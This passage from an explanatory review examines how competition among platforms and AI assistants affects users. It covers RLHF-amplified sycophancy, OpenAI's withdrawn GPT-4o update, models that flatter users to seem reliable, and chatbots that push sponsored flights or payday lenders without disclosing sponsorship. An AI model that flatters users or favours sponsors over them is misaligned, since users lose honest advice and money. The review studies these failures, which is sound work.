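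If both makers offer assistants and the doctor is right for a share s of patients, the makers average s + 1, compared with 2 if she knew the truth. So whenever s is below 1, at least one maker gets less than it would if she were fully informed, and it can inform her by making its own assistant honest. For example, if neither assistant reveals anything, Y's maker gets 0.6, but it would get 1.8 by telling the truth. The doctor therefore learns the truth in every equilibrium.

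The general condition is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs, plus a constant, comes within ε of the user's payoff for every action and every state of the world:

|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε.

Here u is the user's payoff, the U's are the providers' payoffs, and the weights w can't be negative. Mathematicians call the set of all such weighted averages the convex hull. In the drug example, both weights are one half, c is −1 and ε is 0. No single provider's payoff needs to be close to the user's, and nobody needs to know the weights.

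Consulting several biased sources is not enough unless they respond to one another. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose payoffs add up to the judge's. Suppose 60 of 90 defendants are guilty. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor offers no evidence, because the judge would convict everyone anyway. The defence lawyer designs a test that clears all 30 innocent defendants and 30 of the guilty ones. The judge is then right about 60 defendants, the same number as if she had heard no evidence. A prosecutor who anticipated the defence's test would present evidence, because even full disclosure would raise convictions from 30 to 60. When each lawyer responds to the other, the judge decides every case correctly in every equilibrium.

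### Three guarantees

In the formal model, each provider commits to a rule for conducting conversations, for example by releasing a language model with fixed weights. The user knows the rules and chooses how to use the assistants. This is a Stackelberg game with several leaders, and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Collina and colleagues prove three results about the game's equilibria.

The simplest result generalises the drug example. If a perfectly aligned provider could teach the user her best action, her utility is within 2ε of the aligned benchmark in every equilibrium. With an ε of 0.05, it is at most 0.1 below the benchmark. The proof requires that the truth affect her choice in the same way whichever provider reveals it.

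That requirement can fail if a provider can only give her a rough idea of what each action is worth. A user who always takes the option that looks best may then switch because of a tiny difference between two providers' accounts. The next result therefore applies to a user with bounded rationality, who honestly reports her current estimates during the conversation and then picks at random, favouring options that look better. Small differences in what she learns change her choice probabilities only slightly, but she sometimes picks an inferior option. With four options and a sensitivity of 20 in the formula for her choices, this lowers her expected utility by at most about 0.07.

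This result also requires her information and the providers' information to overlap enough that each makes the other less valuable. The conversation has to be long as well. With the same four options and sensitivity, the formula requires more than 10²⁵ rounds to guarantee that the loss from poor estimates is at most 0.1. Real conversations may do far better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

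In the most practical result, a user tries all the providers and then uses only the best one, as an employer might before signing a contract. She again gets within 2ε of what an aligned provider could give her, no matter how much a conversation can convey. If she were getting less, any provider could win her over by offering what an aligned provider would, and at least one would gain by doing so. The result requires that she judge the providers correctly and that they care about her actions even when she uses another provider's assistant.

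### Do real biases cancel?

Biases could also cancel because companies try to serve the user but err in different directions. If each company's errors are independent and average out to zero, the average of enough models will be close to the user's interests. With ten actions and ten states, by the paper's formula, it takes 415 models to bring the average within 0.1 of her payoff for every combination of action and state, with 95% probability.

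Collina and colleagues tested the condition on three kinds of judgement. For ethics, a language model with a particular prompt played the user and scored 1,000 moral scenarios, and the providers were 100 copies of the model with reworded prompts. For films, the target was each film's average rating from real viewers, and the providers were again 100 variants of one prompt. For opinion polls, the users were individual Americans who had answered survey questions, and the providers were nine language models.

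| | Ethical judgements | Film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in squared error, best combination against best single provider | 52% | 75% |
| Providers with a positive weight, out of 100 | about 18 | about 26 |

In the polls too, the best combination matched people's answers better than the best single model, and adding models generally improved the match. The weights matter, because a simple average did worse than the best single provider on films. The ethical and film results also held when the providers had distinct outlooks, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst, or an action fan and a romance fan.

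In small simulated markets with up to six providers, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicts. In most of them, adding a second provider gave her a significant gain.

The tests measured average error, whereas the theorem requires the error to be small in every case. They also used models with different views rather than companies with something to sell. Commercial interests often coincide. For example, both drug makers gain from a prescription even when the best treatment is no drug, and averaging their payoffs doesn't remove that bias.

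Platforms that earn money from engagement have the same bias. In the A/B game, each of them gets 30 from A and 10 from B, so every weighted average of their payoffs ranks A above B, while the user ranks B above A. Adding more such platforms can't satisfy the condition. The two feeds at the start of this section served the user well for a different reason: a platform earned nothing from her unless she joined it.

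### One model for many users

With more than one user, the outcome can depend on whether providers can treat each user differently. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to this case.

Suppose two shops each want to know which of 20 products will sell best. Choosing the right product is worth 1 to a shop, keeping its present stock is worth 0.1, and a blind guess is worth 0.05 on average. Two providers know the answer. Provider 1 gets 0.25 if the first shop chooses correctly and 0.75 if the second shop keeps its present stock, perhaps because it owns a small stake in the first shop and a larger one in a competitor of the second. Provider 2 has the opposite interests.

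If each provider has to offer both shops the same model, there is an equilibrium in which neither provider reveals anything. Both shops keep their stock and get 0.1, and each provider gets 0.75. A provider that revealed the answer would inform both shops, and its payoff would fall to 0.25.

If providers can personalise, staying silent is no longer stable. Provider 1 can tell only the first shop and raise its payoff to 1, and provider 2 can do the same for the second. Both shops then get 1, while each provider gets 0.25. Collina and colleagues compare this to firms that can charge each customer a different price and end up driving one another's prices down.

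They prove that, with personalisation, every user gets close to her benchmark in every equilibrium, as long as the providers' biases about her own actions cancel out. The benchmark is what an aligned provider could achieve with the information that the providers have in common. The result still holds when new users arrive, whatever their preferences. Without personalisation, a single new user can make others worse off. In their example, an existing user's payoff falls from 1 to two-thirds because the provider wants to keep the new user uninformed.

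In the shared model, it is an equilibrium for both providers to stay silent, but also for both to reveal everything. A stronger condition rules out the silent equilibrium when providers can disclose all they know. The condition is that some providers want users to do well and every user matters to at least one of them. On survey data, Collina and colleagues found this condition harder to meet than the weaker one, with errors 30–40% larger.

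Competition reverses the usual worry about personalisation. In Hébert and Zhong's model, a single platform that knew everything about its user could take her whole surplus, but here competition between platforms with the same knowledge leaves that surplus with her. However, each user has to judge for herself how good her personalised model is, because other people's reviews are of different versions.

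### Claims that nobody checks

A user often can't tell how good a recommendation is until she follows it. In *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) study a user whose software assistant asks several platforms for a recommendation and compares their claims. Each item has a true value between 0 and 1, which a platform can overstate without penalty. A platform's payoff is the value of the items that users choose from it.

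Without any check on the claims, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims the maximum of 1, since claiming less would only make the assistant less likely to choose its item. Because the claims are identical, the assistant in effect picks at random. Suppose the user's original platform offers her items worth 0.6, and three others offer items worth 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. With the assistant she averages 0.5, less than she got from her original platform, even though she now has access to the best one.

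Zheng and colleagues then let the assistant keep a record of each platform's past exaggeration and subtract it from the next claim. If a platform claims an item is worth 1 and it turns out to be worth 0.3, an assistant that relies only on its latest experience will subtract 0.7 from that platform's next claim. Even if platforms claim 1 every time, the assistant will still learn to rank them correctly, as long as each platform's exaggeration is steady.

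Their theorem compares her welfare with what she would get if the same assistant, which sometimes picks an inferior item at random, saw every item's true value. With n platforms and T choices, she loses at most about

13.4 × n/T + 5 × δ

at the paper's standard settings, where δ is the most by which any platform's exaggeration towards her can vary. With four platforms, 1,000 choices and a δ of 0.01, the limit is about 0.10. With 16 platforms it is about 0.26. If δ reaches 0.2, the theorem guarantees nothing, because the limit is then as large as the whole range of values.

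More platforms mean more records to build, and the user can check only one item per choice. In an extreme example, her original platform is worth 0.5, one rival is worth 1, and 98 others are worth nothing. All of them claim 1. Over her first 50 choices, she averages at most 0.03. Even after the assistant has found the best platform, it keeps trying others whose claims it hasn't checked. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a better-designed assistant could stop searching sooner.

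They also simulated two markets of 16 platforms that learned how much to exaggerate. One market was artificial, and the other used Amazon's musical instrument listings, sorted into imaginary platforms. The table shows average welfare over 4,096 choices, relative to staying on the original platform.

| | Artificial market | Amazon-based market |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant accepts all claims | −0.039 | −0.014 |
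| Assistant tracks exaggeration | +0.048 | −0.008 |
| Users worse off than on their original platform, with tracking | 33% | 67% |

Tracking helped in both markets, but in the Amazon-based one the average user still did no better than on her original platform. The alternatives there were only slightly better, so random mistakes in choosing among them cancelled the gain. The researchers measured value by the similarity between a product's description and the user's query. When they used a model trained on real ratings instead, the average gain became positive.

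### Entry when some users are naive

Users can also misjudge how a platform will affect them even when they see exactly what it offers. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) studies an established platform and a weaker entrant that each decide how much harmful content to show. Harmful content keeps users longer but leaves them worse off. Naive users, unlike rational ones, don't take this harm into account when they choose a platform.

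This example uses the equilibrium conditions from an earlier version of the paper, *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (2025). A user spends 20 minutes on a feed with no harmful content, which is worth 4 to her on the established platform and 3 on the entrant. Each additional 10% of harmful content keeps her on the feed for 4 more minutes and lowers its value to her by 0.8. Naive users always choose the established platform because they see only its other advantages. Staying off both platforms is worth 0.

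| Share of rational users | Harmful content, established platform alone | Average welfare | Harmful content, established platform facing an entrant | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | −3.2 | 100% | −3.2 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 100% most of the time | −2.0 |
| 70% | 50% | 0 | 12.5% | 3 |

When few users are rational, the established platform ignores them and shows the naive majority only harmful content. The rational users join the entrant. Because they have no good alternative, the entrant adds harmful content until joining is worth 0 to them. Banchio and colleagues prove that strengthening the entrant can't help anyone in this situation.

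When most users are rational, the threat of losing them forces the established platform to match the payoff of 3 that the entrant could offer with a completely clean feed. All users stay and get 3, including the naive ones, who benefit from sharing a feed with rational users.

In the middle row, entry does harm. A monopolist would make only half its feed harmful, to keep the rational users. That feed earns 40 minutes per user, while a fully harmful one earns 60 minutes from each of the naive 60% and nothing from the rest, an average of 36. With an entrant in the market, the established platform would have to reduce harmful content to 12.5% to be sure of keeping the rational users, and would then earn only 25 minutes per user. No fixed choice is stable, so both platforms vary their choices. About 89% of the time, the established platform gives up on the rational users and shows only harmful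 content.

A stronger entrant can make users worse off. Suppose 60% of users are rational. With the original entrant, the established platform keeps everyone, and each user gets 3. If the entrant improves so that its clean feed is worth 3.4, the established platform earns slightly more by exploiting the naive users than by keeping everyone. Average user welfare then falls to about 0.4, and the rational users' average falls to 1.7.

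Banchio and colleagues prove that, for a given market, users do better in an equilibrium where they all stay on the established platform than in any other equilibrium. Market share is therefore a poor guide to how well competition is working in this model, because users benefit most from the entrant when none of them join it. Users get the best possible outcome only if neither platform has an advantage and enough users are rational (at least five in six in the example).

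### Rivals for the same hour

In most of these models, the user commits to one platform, but many people switch between several apps. Platforms then compete for each user's next minute, which can reward different content from competition for her initial choice of platform.

Suppose a user spends an hour on her phone every evening whatever happens. A platform can have a plain design or a compulsive one that makes it hard to switch away. An hour on a plain platform is worth 3 to her and an hour on a compulsive one is worth 1.

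| | Rival is plain | Rival is compulsive |
|---|---|---|
| Platform is plain | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Platform is compulsive | 40 minutes | 30 minutes |

A monopolist would get the full hour with either design, so it has no reason to make its app compulsive. With two platforms, each gains 10 minutes from a compulsive design whatever the other does. They both adopt it and still get 30 minutes each, while the user's payoff falls from 3 to 1.

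The example depends on her hour being fixed, so a platform can gain minutes only by taking them from its rival. If a compulsive design could also keep her up later, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a monopolist would want it too. Ichihashi and Kim, among others, have modelled the incentives of evenly matched platforms to offer harmful but engaging content, and Banchio and colleagues build on their work.

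### What decides the outcome

The models disagree about competition mainly because they make different assumptions about users and about what rivals gain.

| Model | What users can judge | What rivals gain from | Result for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two feeds in the A/B game | Value of each feed before joining | Winning the user's time | Aligned benchmark |
| Drug makers' assistants | Quality of each assistant | The user's actions, with biases that cancel | Aligned benchmark |
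| One model for two shops | Quality of each model | Users' actions, with conflicts over whom to inform | Possibly no useful information |
| Unchecked recommendations | Nothing until after use | Being chosen, weighted by true value | No better than random choice |
| Established platform and entrant | Harm, but only if rational | Minutes | Better, worse or unchanged |
| Two apps and a fixed hour | Not enough to resist compulsive design | Minutes taken from the rival | Worse than monopoly |

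A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing about another. An assistant that tracks platforms' exaggeration helps a user who can recognise a good result after she gets it. If she rates items on impulse, the assistant will learn to treat the platforms that tempt her most as reliable. Teaching users about harmful content makes them better at choosing between feeds, but it doesn't remove the drug makers' shared interest in prescribing.

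The assistant also needs to act in the user's interest. If one of the competing platforms supplied it, that platform could decide whose claims to discount.

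## AI assistants that flatter users or favour sponsors

When a user asks an AI assistant for advice, the advice is the optimiser's action. The company that runs the assistant may gain if the advice favours what the user already believes (sycophancy) or a product whose maker pays for the recommendation. An assistant can be sycophantic even if the company earns nothing from it.

### How approval becomes agreement

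Companies commonly train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training makes the assistant more likely to give answers the reward model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains when this process makes an assistant agree more often with a user's false belief.

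Suppose a user says that antibiotics cure colds, and before this training the assistant would agree with her 30% of the time. Raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60% of the time, perhaps because it seems kinder. The standard reward model converts those 3-to-2 odds into a score difference of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the assistant's odds of agreeing by 1.5^β, where β measures how strongly training favours high scores.

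| Training pressure (β) | Chance that the assistant agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 5 | 76% |

A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong habit in the assistant. The example gives all agreeing answers the same score. When scores vary, light training shifts the assistant toward whichever group of answers has the higher average score. Agreeing answers can have the lower average even when a majority of raters prefers them in most comparisons. For example, if raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% to 45% in nine comparisons out of ten, but prefer the correction 95% to 5% in the tenth, the correction has the higher average score. Training has little effect if the assistant almost never agreed with the false belief to begin with.

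Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated and scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common, and the effect grew with the number of replies. On the other questions, the same procedure made sycophancy rarer.

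Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would keep the chance of agreement at 30%. But the trainer needs a reliable way to detect such answers, and they haven't tested whether the correction preserves the other benefits of training.

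They conjecture that the bias is worst when users rate the answers to their own questions, because a user who has a misconception when asking is likely to still have it when rating. Thumbs-up buttons collect this kind of rating.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that the company released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Because the company changed several things at once, its account doesn't show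 how much the ratings contributed.

Before the launch, OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the company's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response. By 27 April, the company had concluded that this was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

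Like the maker of the smart pantry, OpenAI seems to have gained little from the behaviour and reversed it within days. A trial that measures approval is a poor safeguard against a model trained to win approval, because sycophancy raises the score. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the trial results look good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised training and instructions that explicitly steer the model away from sycophancy.

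### Flattery as a way to look reliable

Companies may have an incentive to build assistants that flatter users even without a reward for agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) studies a company that gains nothing when its assistant agrees with a user but wants the assistant to look as reliable as advertised.

Suppose a user expects to owe $5,000 in tax, and the assistant finds evidence that points to $7,000. The company has advertised the model's results in mathematics, but she can infer little from them about how well it handles tax. If the model is as reliable on tax as it is advertised to be in mathematics, its honest estimate might move 90% of the way from her expectation to the evidence, to $6,800. If its evidence on tax is much noisier, the honest estimate might move only 40% of the way, to $5,800. Honest answers from a less reliable model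 therefore tend to stay closer to what the user expected, so an answer far from her expectation is a sign of reliability.

The company chooses in advance how the less reliable model will turn its honest estimates into answers. The user knows this rule, but not whether she is dealing with the less reliable model or one that is as good as advertised. She may check an answer, which in the model reveals the truth. The company then maximises the average of

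ln [P(as reliable as advertised) / P(less reliable)],

where the probabilities are her beliefs after she has seen the answer and the result of any check. Cheng and Reshidi justify this objective by imagining a user who gathers evidence over many questions and leaves once she is sufficiently convinced that the model falls short. The company keeps her longest if each answer gives her as little such evidence as possible.

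In the paper's first theorem, the user checks every answer with the same probability, and the company's best rule always exaggerates. The table applies the paper's formula to the tax example.

| Share of answers she checks | Honest departure from $5,000 multiplied by | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | $6,200 |
| A quarter | 1.25 | $6,000 |
| All | 1.10 | $5,880 |

Without checks, the company stretches the answers until they are as widely spread as those of a model that is as good as advertised. Checks discourage this by revealing that the stretched answers are further from the truth. But the resulting penalty grows with the square of the distortion, while the benefit grows only in proportion to it, so a small exaggeration still benefits the company even if the user checks everything.

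The second theorem covers a user who checks surprising answers more often. This can be sensible, for instance if her boss will blame her for an error only when she departs from the usual practice. Any check hurts the less reliable model, even when it answers honestly, because its errors are larger. In the example, one check of an honest answer does on average as much damage as dividing the odds in the formula by five. The company can avoid some checks by answering closer to $5,000. If her checking rises steeply enough with surprise, every optimal rule is sycophantic for some answers, meaning it places them closer to her expectation than the honest estimate is. For example, if she always checks very surprising answers and the increase is steep, this happens whenever she checks fewer than about 75% of the answers that match her expectation.

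The proof starts from a rule that is never sycophantic. Such a rule can't give answers near the user's expectation more often than an honest model would. But once the company allows for the risk that she checks, it does best by giving more of these answers than an honest model would give. It can therefore improve on the rule by moving some answers towards her expectation, so a rule that is never sycophantic can't be optimal. The company may still exaggerate far from her expectation. In a numerical example by Cheng and Reshidi, the user checks almost none of the unsurprising answers and up to a quarter of the surprising ones. The best rule is sycophantic for about 85% of the model's estimates and exaggerates the rest.

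The third theorem lets the advertised reliability approach perfection. Almost any error that a check uncovers then counts heavily against the model, so avoiding checks matters more than giving bold answers. In the limit, the company chooses the answer that minimises

chance of a check × [leftover uncertainty + (answer − honest estimate)²].

Suppose the user's own guess has a standard deviation of $1,000. She checks 20% of answers that match her guess, and that rate rises by one percentage point for every $100 an answer differs from it. The best answer is then about $5,690 instead of the honest $5,800. Shading the answer by $110 reduces the chance of a check by about 4% but increases the expected squared error by only 2%. If the advertised reliability is high enough, the same happens across any range of estimates where users check more surprising answers more often.

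For a given advertised reliability, the model predicts that sycophancy is worst on topics where the assistant is moderately well informed. Sycophancy disappears when the assistant is nearly as reliable as advertised, because there is little shortfall to conceal. It also disappears when the assistant has almost no information about a topic, because its honest estimates would all be close to what the user already expected, which would reveal the shortfall.

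The result also depends on answers being estimates on a scale. In a 2006 model by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, a source chooses between two answers, and conforming makes it look reliable even without selective checking. If one answer is right 80% of the time, a perfect source gives that answer 80% of the time, while an honest source that is right 70% of the time gives it only 62% of the time. The weaker source can therefore look more like a perfect one by giving the likely answer more often.

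Cheng and Reshidi prove that no pattern of checking makes honesty the company's best policy. They analyse what a company would gain from flattery, but don't calculate how much the user loses or test whether any company designs its assistant with that gain in mind. The user loses because she doesn't know whether she is dealing with the less reliable model. If she knew she was, she could undo the distortion completely, because she knows the rule.

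### What flattery does to decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested the common fear that sycophantic advice pushes users further in the direction they were already leaning. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest some money, how much to give to a stranger, or what earnings to forecast for a company. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. They then made about a third of the decisions alone, another third after talking to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, and the rest after talking to a chatbot instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

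The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. Yet it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its arguments that supported the participant's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between opposite-leaning groups, in standard deviations | −0.22 | −0.03 |

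Without a chatbot, the two groups ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap. The more sycophantic one had no statistically significant effect. The ordinary chatbot produced at least marginally significant convergence in ten of the 30 decisions and divergence in only one, which was how much to pay for two bags of coffee. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

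Decisions can converge without improving, but where a decision had a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Biased advice can contain useful information, and a chatbot that gives 62% of its arguments to one side still gives 38% to the other.

In the A/B game's terms, these results compare the chatbot with the outside option of deciding alone. The experiment had no impartial chatbot, so it doesn't measure how far users fell short of the aligned benchmark. The more sycophantic chatbot's weaker results suggest that a more balanced one would have brought people closer still.

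### Users who allow for the slant

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the convergence with a model in which users expect flattery and discount it. Suppose two people are deciding how much of $100 to invest. One leans towards $70 and the other towards $30, and the chatbot's information points to $50. The chatbot shifts its advice towards each person's leaning by an amount called the slant. Each person removes the slant she expects from the advice, then chooses the amount halfway between her leaning and the corrected advice.

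| Slant | Slant they allow for | Advice they hear | What they invest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | – | $70 and $30 | $40 |
| $8 | $8 | $58 and $42 | $60 and $40 | $20 |
| $16 | $16 | $66 and $34 | $60 and $40 | $20 |
| $16 | $8 | $66 and $34 | $64 and $36 | $28 |
| $30 | $0 | $80 and $20 | $75 and $25 | $50 |

If users know the slant, its size makes no difference, because they can correct for it and recover the same information. The slant matters only when it is larger than they allow for. The more sycophantic chatbot in the experiment may have had less effect because participants discounted its advice only as much as they would an ordinary chatbot's. A naive user discounts too little even when the slant is ordinary, and if the slant is large enough, as in the last row, advice moves people's views further apart. In line with this, participants who used AI at least weekly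 converged more than those who used it less, perhaps because they had learned what to expect.

Knowing about a slant doesn't always make people resist it, though. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support. Participants described one-sided validation and dependency, and kept using the chatbots despite knowing the risks, often because they couldn't get or afford other help.

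Conlon and Schwardmann also looked for signs that the market would produce more flattery. They sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but sycophancy showed no upward trend after 2024. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one and were, if anything, less willing to use it again. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's trial, in which users liked the update. Users may want only a limited amount of flattery, or those in OpenAI's trial may have liked other things about the update. Three-minute, low-stakes conversations also can't show how preferences develop over months of personal use.

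### Recommending the dearer flight

Biased advice is harder to discount when the user doesn't know which way it leans. Flattery leans toward her own opinion, which she knows, but she may not know who is paying the assistant. *Ads in AI Chatbots* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The site's instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour certain airlines that paid the site a commission. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and another that cost about half as much.

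Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users whose messages suggested they were well off and 49% of those who seemed poorer. When the site instructed the models to consider only the customer's interests, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but the rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini were often above 90%.

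In another test, the user asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. All the models sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, but in about 65% of the cases where the models mentioned the alternative, on average, they didn't disclose that it was sponsored. Unlike the judge in Bayesian persuasion, this user doesn't know how the model chooses what to tell her, so she can't correct for it.

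The most worrying test involved a user in serious financial trouble. The instructions encouraged the models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models tested recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, so a model can accept a sponsorship instruction and still decline to apply it when it would do harm.

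These models were following a suggestion in their instructions and had not been trained to earn commissions. Most responded much more to the user's wealth than to the size of the commission. The tests therefore measure how readily a model goes along with its operator. A system trained on revenue might behave differently, and its operator might not notice the harm to users. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes a way to audit travel assistants, points out that an ordinary trial of two versions records only whether the traveller booked. Bookings can rise just as much when an assistant pushes travellers towards options with higher commissions as when it finds them a better match.

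### Asking for a table

Users can do something about this themselves. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They then added a short request to the user's message in the flight test.

| What the user adds | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open-weight models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
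|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The starting rates depend on which language model classifies the replies. One classifier counted 47% of the open-weight models' replies as recommending the sponsored flight, and another counted 71% of the same replies. But the table request brought the rate below 2% whichever classifier was used.

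The winning request combines the table with an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. On most of the models, that instruction works nearly as well without a table, though the paper's title credits the table. The user has in effect replaced the operator's vague preference with a precise rule of her own. She can do this for flights because she knows what she wants and can see the prices. It would be harder for a laptop or an insurance policy, where she is asking for advice because she can't judge quality.

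The experiment also holds the operator's strategy fixed. If many users asked for tables, an operator that relied on commissions could give the assistant firmer instructions or a list without the cheapest flights. The results show how the models respond to the request now, but they don't describe an equilibrium.

In the new tests, the ten open-weight models still promoted payday loans in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. These counts include any reply that named a lender or mentioned such loans, even as a warning, but Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and judged the overcount to be small. They tried the added requests only on flights, so we don't know whether one would help with payday loans. They argue that someone in financial distress is in no position to compare offers, and that the protection has to come from the model's safety training.

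### Which assistants carry advertising

ChatGPT has carried advertisements since February 2026. By August they were generating revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service and that it was available in 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of countries at 83. Maier and colleagues note that Google has shown advertisements on desktop computers since May 2025 in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. Travel and shopping sites such as Booking.com and Amazon also run assistants that recommend products sold on the site, which is closer to the situation Wu and colleagues tested.

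OpenAI says its advertising follows published principles, helps people find products that fit their needs, and helps pay for the free version of ChatGPT. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a specialised language model infers what the user wants over several messages, runs an auction among advertisers and places the winner's advertisement. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) describes a visual advertising format that appears while the user waits for ChatGPT to generate an image.

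The models in the flight and loan experiments had instructions to promote sponsors in the answer itself, so those experiments don't show that ChatGPT's answers favour its advertisers. A user can more easily recognise and discount an ad that is separate from the answer. But the ad still gives the company a reason to care how long she stays and what she asks about, which recreates the conflict over her attention in Hébert and Zhong's model.

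## How large the conflict is on real platforms

The models show how a platform can gain at its users' expense, but the size of users' losses on real platforms has to be measured. The aligned benchmark is hard to measure because researchers have no equally capable feed that maximises user welfare. Instead, they compare people's current feeds with differently ranked ones, their actual use with the amount they would choose in advance, and their lives with and without the platform. Most of the average gaps they find are small, but in one experiment the average user was worse off than if nobody nearby had used the platform.

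### New rankings on live platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts before the page appeared. A random group kept the platforms' own rankings, and the rest got one of five alternatives. Two moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. Another two replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or that both parties' supporters would value. The fifth added news from credible sources.

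| Outcome | Average effect of the five rankings |
|---|---|
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Reported experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Hostility between the parties' supporters | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Well-being | No significant effect |

If a platform's ranking already maximised the time users spent there, any change to the ranking would reduce that time. Changing the ranking reduced it on Facebook but not on X, so X could apparently have reduced hostility without users spending less time there. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform must choose between society's interests and its own.

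Users, however, reported slightly worse experiences, mainly under the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. These rankings added posts from accounts the users didn't follow, which may have replaced posts they valued. All but one of the rankings were designed to reduce hostility, and none was designed to give each user what she would value most, so the experiment provides little evidence about the aligned benchmark. It does show that users can be less satisfied with a feed designed for a worthier goal than engagement.

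*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on X, which let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some of the 4,965 users who finished had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment, and others had not.

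Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on their well-being. Switching users the other way lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and also had no significant effect on well-being.

The two switches may have had different effects because the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after they switched it off. Their chronological feed was therefore not the one they would have had without the algorithm. The people in the two groups also differed. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default, and they may respond to an algorithm differently from everyone else.

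### Asking users about each post

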